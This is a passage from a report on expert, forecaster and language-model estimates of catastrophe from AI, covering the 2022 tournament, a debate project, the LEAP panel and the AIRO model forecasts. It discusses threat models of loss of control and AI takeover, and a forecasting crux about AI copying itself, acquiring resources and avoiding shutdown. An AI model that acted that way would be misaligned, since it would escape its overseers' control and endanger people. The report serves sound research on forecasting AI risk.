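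The models agreed with each other far more than the researchers did. The middle 90% of the models' estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23 for the researchers. These figures slightly overstate the models' agreement, because each model's estimate is an average of five runs, which reduces random variation, while each researcher answered only once. Kauk's reliability figures suggest that single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, about a quarter of the researchers'.

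More expensive models gave higher estimates. Kauk used price as a rough stand-in for capability and found that each tenfold increase in price multiplied the odds of catastrophe by 1.29. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. From the cheap end of the range, at $0.03 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one), to the expensive end at $16, the price rises by a factor of about 530, or 2.7 tenfold steps. The odds therefore rise by

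1.29^2.7 ≈ 2

which takes a typical model from 7.0% to 13.2%. Newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones, but they agreed more closely. Letting a model reason for longer before it answered barely changed its estimate, though it raised the top of the 90% range by 2.7 points at the maximum setting.

On the tool-or-agent question, the models largely agreed. Kauk gave them four possible causes: loss of control over AI, competition that pushes people to deploy unsafe systems, failures within organisations, and malicious use. They chose loss of control in 88% of answers and competition in 10%, while malicious use rounded to zero. When Grace's team asked researchers in 2023 how much concern various scenarios deserved over thirty years, 73% said "substantial" or "extreme" for dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses. The two results are compatible, because an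 attack with a virus could kill millions and deserve great concern without being the most likely way for humanity to end.

### Why 241 models don't count as 241 witnesses

Kauk doesn't think the models' agreement is the kind of evidence that agreement among independent people would be. When people answer separately, their individual mistakes tend to cancel out, but the models learned from much of the same text. That text probably included expert surveys and perhaps this question with its published results. Surveys, experts, forecasters or the like were mentioned in 18% of the explanations, and others may have drawn on them without saying so. Developers also train models on how to answer sensitive questions, often in similar ways. The 10% is therefore probably something like an average of what people have written, adjusted by that training.

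A standard formula shows how quickly shared mistakes reduce the value of a large group. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of r, then n models are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Kauk didn't measure r, and nobody could without knowing the true risk. But suppose it were 0.5. Then 241 models would be worth about two, and another thousand models of the same kind would add almost nothing. If they had all absorbed the same mistaken estimate, they would agree just as closely.

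The link with price is harder to explain by copying alone, because cheap models have presumably learned from the published surveys too. Kauk suggests that more capable models may have some information about their own abilities and base their estimates partly on it. Earlier experiments found that language models can to some degree predict which questions they will get right. He says his results would fit this idea but don't establish it. A more capable model might equally have learned more of what worried specialists have written, or be better at recalling it. Kauk suggests testing whether a model's estimate varies with its measured abilities, and training a model on text without the published estimates to see whether it still answers about 10%.

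## The forecasters and experts who argued for weeks and did not converge

The researchers in Grace's survey had about 16 minutes to answer and no one to debate with. In 2022 and again in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, paid forecasters and experts to argue about the danger for weeks. Each time, the two sides finished almost as far apart as they had started.

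### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. About half were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within two years. The rest were experts, about 30 of them on AI. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but her tables include answers from 88 superforecasters, so she probably swapped the two figures.

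Over four stages, participants refined their forecasts in teams, and each team wrote up its members' arguments. Participants could win money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that helped others forecast better.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends for such questions. Participants predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and those who came closest scored best. People who were good at this gave lower estimates of the danger. That would be a reason to trust low estimates if the skill carried over to predicting distant events, but nobody has shown that it does. The superforecasters' advantage also came from predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members often compare forecasts.

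The table shows each group's median. A catastrophe here means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes a fall in the population to fewer than 5,000.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
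| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is about six times the superforecasters', and their probability of extinction is about eight times as high. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, rather than whether that catastrophe would kill everyone. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4%) but much less likely to cause extinction (0.074%).

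Members of each group disagreed enormously, which the medians don't show. In the tournament's published data, the highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Most of the AI experts' answers fall between one in a thousand and near certainty.

The experts were also an unusual sample. According to comments beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts who found the subject far-fetched may have been the least likely to sign up or stay.

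*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion moved neither side much. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled spending 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waiting more than a week for comments, by which time the details were no longer fresh. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

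Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' figure.

### Eight weeks on AI alone

The blogger Scott Alexander offered a simpler explanation in *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten. He suggested that many participants had hardly met the arguments about AI before, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other topics. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller project on AI alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes that project in detail.

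They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put it above 10%. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned group. The participants debated on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, during which they had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky and questioned specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind.

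Everyone estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. An outcome counted only if humanity died out, or if the population stayed below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live comfortably under the permanent control of AI wouldn't count, so these estimates leave out much of what other people mean by disempowerment.

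| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

After two months, every sceptic was still less worried than every member of the concerned group. Estimates had moved only slightly, and mostly for reasons other than the debate. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason. Only the sixth gave a reason that sounds like it came from the discussion, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

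The narrow definition doesn't explain the gap either. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median estimate was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

### Understanding without agreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the stalemate and found moderate evidence against the first, poor engagement. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. At the end, both groups listed the three best arguments on each side, and the lists largely matched. Concerned participants knew that sceptics doubted arguments without real-world evidence and thought it very hard to kill everyone. Sceptics knew that the concerned group considered alignment an unsolved technical problem and expected competition to make developers careless.

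A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's arguments omitted the first point on that group's own list, that many things must go *right* for humanity to survive. This may be the most important point on the list, so people who can recite an opponent's arguments might still not see the problem as the opponent does. Three of the 11 concerned participants also said they were dissatisfied with the other group.

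Still, the result counts against Field's suggestion that scepticism comes mainly from unfamiliarity. These sceptics spent the equivalent of two working weeks on the subject, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points. They were mostly professional-standard forecasters, though, and AI researchers might react differently.

### Looking for a crux

The two groups may have expected different things of the next few years. If so, finding out whether some event had happened should bring their views together. A question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger question is called a crux. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all to be settled by 2030. Everyone gave quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four. For each crux, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider existential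 catastrophe if it happened.

A good crux must be capable of changing a person's estimate and must also have a reasonable chance of doing so. A robot uprising in 2029 would change every sceptic's mind, but since sceptics are almost sure it won't happen, they expect to learn almost nothing by waiting to see. Rosenberg and colleagues measured this expected learning as the "value of information". Their published values match a standard formula:

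value = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)]

In this formula, p is the person's present estimate of catastrophe, c is the chance that the crux happens, and p₁ and p₀ are the estimates the person would give if it did or didn't happen. H measures uncertainty, with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is zero for someone who is certain and highest at 50%. The value is how much learning the answer should reduce the person's uncertainty on average.

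A forecaster might put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. Their estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28% if AI does learn this and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. On average, learning the answer to this crux would remove about 2% of their uncertainty about catastrophe (0.0045 out of 0.217, measured as entropy with base-10 logarithms). That is typical of the concerned group's best questions.

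Several popular topics had no informational value for the median person in either group, including whether American economic growth would average 4% and whether the government would require testing of AI systems. Each side would learn most before 2030 from whether people like themselves changed their minds. For the sceptics, these people were superforecasters, and for the concerned group, five well-known alignment researchers. If those researchers became less worried, the concerned group would lower their estimates and the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs, so the gap would narrow. But both groups thought this unlikely, and if the researchers stay as worried as they are, the concerned group's estimates should rise. On average, therefore, learning the answer should leave the two sides further apart.

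A second measure, the "value of discrimination", is how much the answer to a question should reduce the disagreement between two people. The question that scored highest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would report by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". The incidents of 2026 are relevant to this question, but it remains open until its deadline.

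The calculation for one typical pair shows why even this crux does little. A sceptic with the alias Blake put catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant called Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found the abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would grow to about 30.3 points. If it didn't, Yael would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2. Combining their two forecasts gives the discovery a probability of about 22%, so the gap they should expect is

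0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

That is about one percentage point less than before, or 5% of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues' own logarithmic measure gives 5.35%. The two would come closer mainly if nothing alarming happened and Yael became less worried. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, raising their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but gave the discovery only a 1% chance.

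No single event on the list of cruxes would decide the matter for both sides, but events before 2030 could still settle more than 5% of the argument. The 5% figure is for one question, and nobody asked participants what they would think if several surprising things happened together. Small values are also partly a result of arithmetic. Someone who now gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later believing it is 1% or more, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

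The conditional forecasts were unstable as well. One crux was whether AI would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. In a ten-minute forecast, the concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe after such events was 37%. When they spent an hour on a version of the same question, it was 17%, lower than their estimate without any such disaster. Presumably some thought that deaths on that scale would frighten governments into acting. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their estimates, yet three lowered theirs during the project because of the political response.

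### Powerful AI soon, human decline much later

The groups agreed far more about how capable AI will become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics expected powerful AI but doubted that it would soon take over. The median concerned participant expected AI to have replaced humans as the main force that determines the future by 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

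Sceptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. Even if AI can do more than 95% of cognitive tasks, many important ones may still need people, as the sceptics thought had happened with self-driving cars. Robots may improve more slowly than software, and an AI would need robots to gain power in the physical world. People may also decide not to use the AI they have built. The median sceptic saw a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment, compared with 4% among the concerned group.

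Some sceptics expected AI to remain more like a tool than an agent, with effects comparable to those of the internet. Others thought it would become an agent but that people or other AI systems would keep it under control. The groups' estimates for different routes to extinction by 2100 reflect these views. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction and a 0.5% chance that people would deliberately use AI to cause it. The sceptics thought deliberate human use was slightly more likely, at 0.03% against 0.02%. They also gave a higher chance than the concerned group that misuse would cause a collapse in human well-being (4% against 2%).

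The two sides nearly agree on the total risk over a thousand years. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about severe harms from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When AI first causes severe harm | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At no time before 3023 | 70% | 60% |

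These are separate medians, so the columns don't have to add up to 100%. In the last row, the sceptics' forecasts imply a 30% chance of severe harm within a thousand years, and the concerned group's imply 40%. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the disagreement is largely about the long term, especially about when AI will far surpass people and how often it will develop dangerous goals.

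The two groups may agree less than they appear to, because the total combines extinction with misery that people could recover from, and each group may have had quite different disasters in mind. There is also no record of successful forecasts for the year 3000. Still, the agreement shows that a sceptic with an estimate of 0.12% isn't necessarily saying that AI is safe. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce various existential risks.

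### What each side takes for granted

The remaining explanation is that the groups see the world differently, not just AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments about the future usually fail. The concerned group started from the fact that humans, a more intelligent species, wiped out large mammals on most continents when they arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Sceptics applied this to the claim that AI would kill everyone, and the concerned group applied it to the claim that humanity would go on living safely beside something much smarter.

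One concerned participant, under the alias Teshi, explained how this produces such different numbers. A sceptic lists the things that must go wrong before humanity dies out and multiplies their probabilities. If there are five and each has a 30% chance, extinction has a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. A concerned person lists the things that must go right. If there are five and each has an 80% chance, humanity survives with a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the risk is 67%. Neither person has made a mistake in the multiplication. They have chosen different outcomes as the one that happens by default. (Both sums also treat the steps as independent, which they probably aren't.)

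Some outside evidence supports this explanation. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which suggests that the estimates reflect a general outlook as well as an opinion about AI. But Rosenberg and colleagues inferred the clash of worldviews from what participants wrote and didn't test it separately. One commenter on the institute's summary objected that the concerned participants might trust long theoretical arguments only on this subject, which would be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because there are no past examples. Asking the same 22 people about an unrelated controversy would help decide between these views.

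A third reader thought the sceptics had won. He wrote that if an argument fails to persuade clever people whom the organisers chose for their record of good predictions, that is a strong sign the argument isn't good enough. This deserves more weight if their record extends to predictions about AI.

### The forecasts that came due by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat educated members of the public, but as individuals, neither beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one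 that extends the current trend.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability they gave in 2022 to what later happened. The first three rows are standard tests for language models, covering mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts.

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
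| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI reached the olympiad standard in July 2025. The median superforecaster had expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. The experts came closer on all four questions, but anyone who expected rapid progress in AI would have done better on each, so the four results are not independent. In climate technology, expecting faster progress made forecasts less accurate. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

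Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about existential risk. The most accurate quarter was not clearly more or less worried than the rest, so the results give no general reason to prefer the low estimates for 2100 to the high ones.

The errors about AI still matter because some sceptics argued that 2100 was too early for an AI dangerous enough to kill everyone. If progress is much faster than they thought, that argument weakens and their estimates should rise, though the tournament's figures suggest a limit to how far. Superforecasters who assumed AGI by 2070 still put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, half the experts' estimate without that assumption. Passing a mathematics test early is weak evidence of whether a system will have dangerous goals or whether people will keep control of it.

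A larger test comes in 2030, when more of the tournament's questions and nearly all of the cruxes can be scored. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. Even if one side clearly wins, the forecasts that matter most look seventy years further ahead, and nearly all the evidence on forecasting skill concerns events within two years. Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers behind both projects, and his colleagues studied forecasts of slow political changes. They found that experts could still beat simple extrapolation on some questions over 25 years, but were much less accurate than over two years.

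## Forecasts made in 2026 for slow and rapid AI progress

The 2022 forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, and estimates of the danger may depend heavily on that speed. The Forecasting Research Institute now asks about speed and danger together. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and asks the same people new questions roughly once a month for three years.

### The panel and its scenarios

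The panel includes 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also take part. Most of the public group were especially engaged participants in earlier studies, so they may be more used to forecasting than people in an opinion poll. The institute weights their answers to match the US population.

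Most questions are about checkable outcomes, such as the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars make in 2030. The institute hopes this encourages disciplined thinking, and the results will show over time whose forecasts deserve trust. Panelists also explain their reasons in writing.

An expert's profession seems to make little difference to their forecasts. In the first three waves of questions, the institute made 408 comparisons between different kinds of expert and found a significant difference in 32 (7.8%), not far above the 5% expected by chance. This doesn't rule out the split that Field and colleagues found between universities and leading AI companies, because only 20 of the industry members work at one of the five leading companies that the institute lists.

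The institute asks about speed by describing three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. It writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The moderate scenario lies between them.

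In 2025, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say at the end of 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario, and 28% to choose the slow one. The institute first reported these figures as probabilities, but changed the wording after a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that they are predicted vote shares. Someone certain that the moderate scenario will win would still answer 23% for the rapid one if they expected 23% of the panel to choose it.

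A later wave suggests a lower probability for the rapid scenario. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If they do agree, the median expert expected a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. AGI here means AI that outperforms a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The rapid scenario also requires physical skills, and it requires all of this by 2030.

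Experts may again have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the same wave, they forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos could already do so on tasks that take 3.1 hours.

### Catastrophe in each scenario

Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included questions about a global catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, or more than 800 million people at the present world population. The estimates for each scenario come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and those made without any assumption about progress come from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

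| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The forecast risk is about twelve times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress for 2030, and five times higher for the later dates. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that this is mainly because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, as some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into imposing protective rules first.

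Part of the disagreement about danger is therefore disagreement about which kind of AI will exist. Suppose two experts both accept the 2% and the 10%, and consider only those two scenarios. The first thinks AI will probably remain an assistant and gives rapid progress a 10% chance, while the second gives it 90%. Their overall estimates are:

- first expert: 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%
- second expert: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%

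The second sounds more than three times as worried, but they agree completely about how dangerous each kind of AI would be.

Different expectations about the speed of AI progress can't explain the most extreme disagreements. On the median expert's figures, even someone certain of the scenario would give an estimate between 2% and 10%. The sceptics and the concerned group who debated for eight weeks both expected very capable AI this century, but their final estimates, for a narrower outcome, were 0.12% and 20%.

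The scenarios also fit the distinction between tools and agents only loosely. They describe what AI can do, and a system that surpasses the best scientists could in principle just report its answers, as Karnofsky proposed. The scenarios stop at 2030, so even in the slow one, far more powerful AI could still arrive in the following seventy years. The 2% therefore isn't an estimate for a world in which AI stays a tool.

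The figures also don't prove that speeding up AI would *cause* a fivefold increase in risk. Progress may be rapid because companies are racing and governments have few rules, and those conditions would be dangerous in themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* uses an election to illustrate the general point. A weak economy can help the opposition win and then stay weak, so the opposition's victory predicts a bad economy without causing it.

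The median forecast of 5% by 2100 is less than half the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, even though AI has since advanced faster than those experts expected. The most likely explanation is that LEAP includes many economists and policy specialists, while the tournament's experts had unusually close ties to effective altruism.

The institute also asked about a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert put the risk at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of it to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. If the 2% risk from AI is 30% of the total, the total is just under 7%, which leaves almost 5 points for other causes, about the same as in the rapid scenario. This estimate is rough because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly, but experts apparently don't expect powerful AI to make other catastrophes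 much less likely. Some panelists questioned separating AI from other causes, because they thought it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without it was hard to imagine.

### Smaller harms that people can check

The institute also asked whether, by the end of 2050, AI would drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

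Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens, there is a 25% chance it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. For the experts, that implies an overall chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Fewer expected it to come from transport accidents or from people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Hardly any of these harms require an AI with its own goals. For example, a software tool can cause deaths if it miscalculates the load on a power grid in winter and a hospital loses its heating.

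The public gave the lowest figure even though Americans are generally more negative about AI than experts are. In Wave 8, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Superforecasters can be both the most hopeful group and the most likely to predict a deadly accident without contradiction, because a technology can benefit a country and still kill people, as electricity does. The public also predicted slower AI progress than experts did in 71% of comparable forecasts in the first three waves, and people who expect AI to do less may also think it has fewer chances to cause an accident.

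Estimates of serious harm can be much higher when researchers ask about each risk separately. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. They surely aren't independent, and the experts could count intangible harm to civilisation as a catastrophe, not just a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Even so, these estimates are hard to reconcile with the 16% chance that LEAP's experts gave for a similar period, with a threshold of only 50 deaths.

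Forecasts of cybercrime losses can be checked sooner. Losses reported to the FBI doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The rapid-progress forecast is about one and a half times the slow one, whereas for catastrophe it is five times. AI that imitates voices and writes personalised messages is already very useful to fraudsters, so cybercrime losses depend less on AI becoming superhuman.

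Experts also saw a danger in how governments might use AI. Of the ten largest economies, the Economist Intelligence Unit now classes only China and Russia as authoritarian. The median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that, with rapid AI progress, at least two more will join them by 2040. Panelists who expected this mentioned better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. Such a regime could leave people with little control over their future even if its AI followed every order.

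Experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because the question covered only first public releases, and the company had already released both models.

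### The benefits of rapid progress

The most dangerous scenario also brings the greatest benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about these benefits in Wave 10, between 16 June and 7 July 2026, and published the results in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

| Median expert's forecast | Recent level | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
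| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

Experts also expected growth in advanced economies to reach 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, more than double the recent rate. They expected little extra growth in poorer countries, and some feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries. Many doubted that new drugs would soon greatly reduce deaths from the three diseases, because poverty and weak health systems keep the death toll high. Forecasters expected life satisfaction, now 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, to barely change by 2040 whether AI progress is slow or rapid.

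Whether these gains are worth the danger depends partly on how bad a catastrophe would be. Rapid progress adds 8 percentage points to the risk by 2100. That increase amounts to an expected loss of 0.8% of humanity if the catastrophe killed exactly a tenth of people, and 8% if it killed everyone. The catastrophe question covers both cases, so two people could accept every figure in both tables and still disagree about whether to slow AI down.

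### Forecasts by four language models

On 11 September 2026, the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a website of forecasts by language models. It uses the four eligible models that score highest on an index of AI capabilities, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. AIRO repeats this every week and publishes the median forecast.

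The first forecasts put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity at 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are three times and about two and a half times the LEAP experts' figures. The models' forecast for catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was also higher, at 19% against the experts' 10%, but most of that difference comes from AI. Subtracting the AI figures leaves about 7% for the models and 5% for the experts.

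For 2050, the four models' estimates ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two models' estimates must average 6%, and neither can be below 4.5%. Three models therefore roughly agreed, and Opus 5 was far lower. Replacing one model could noticeably change the published median even if nothing in the world had changed.

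Like the experts, the models forecast more danger if progress was faster. When the forecasts assumed a high capability score in six months' time, one that each model gave only a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, the forecast for 2030 rose from 0.47% to about 0.67%, a factor of 1.42.

### Whether to trust the models

The reason to take these forecasts seriously is that AI systems have recently done well on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on topics such as economic data and elections. In July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and one ranked above them for the first time on questions taken from forecasting platforms. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* notes that the human forecasts date from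 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. The leading system was also a specialised one that combines several models. General-purpose models, which AIRO uses, were about six months behind such systems, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. It also suspects that models copy existing forecasts. When GPT-4.5, an older model, was given prediction-market prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. No market reliably prices human extinction, but a model searching the web can find many published estimates, including LEAP's. As with the 241 models that Kauk tested, agreement may partly reflect what the models have read.

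A forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a model can do a week of human research in half an hour and base nearly every part of a forecast on how often similar things happened before. Using past frequencies is models' greatest strength, but it may help least in forecasting a catastrophe caused by superhuman AI, because there are no similar events to count.

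AIRO also has weaknesses of its own. In a test in about 2025, the institute found that the models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its staff told Scott Alexander that they still thought models were worse at conditional questions than the best superforecasters. They also said that a model told to assume very fast progress raises its answers to every question about AI without working out the consequences. This is a reason to doubt the factor of 1.42. Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it then did so.

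The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more fundamentally to forecasts of extinction by AI, whether people or models make them. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that any such probability is a guess, because there are no comparable past events or reliable theory to base it on, and that governments shouldn't base costly policies on it. By contrast, an insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can partly calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable.

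Waiting for results won't do much to show which forecasts of the largest risks were accurate. AIRO put the chance of an AI catastrophe within twelve months at 0.01%. If none occurs, that outcome will fit a forecast of 1% almost as well, although 1% is a hundred times higher. The questions about cybercrime and deadly accidents can show much sooner who forecasts well, but someone who predicts fraud accurately may still be wrong about extinction.

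## The argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone

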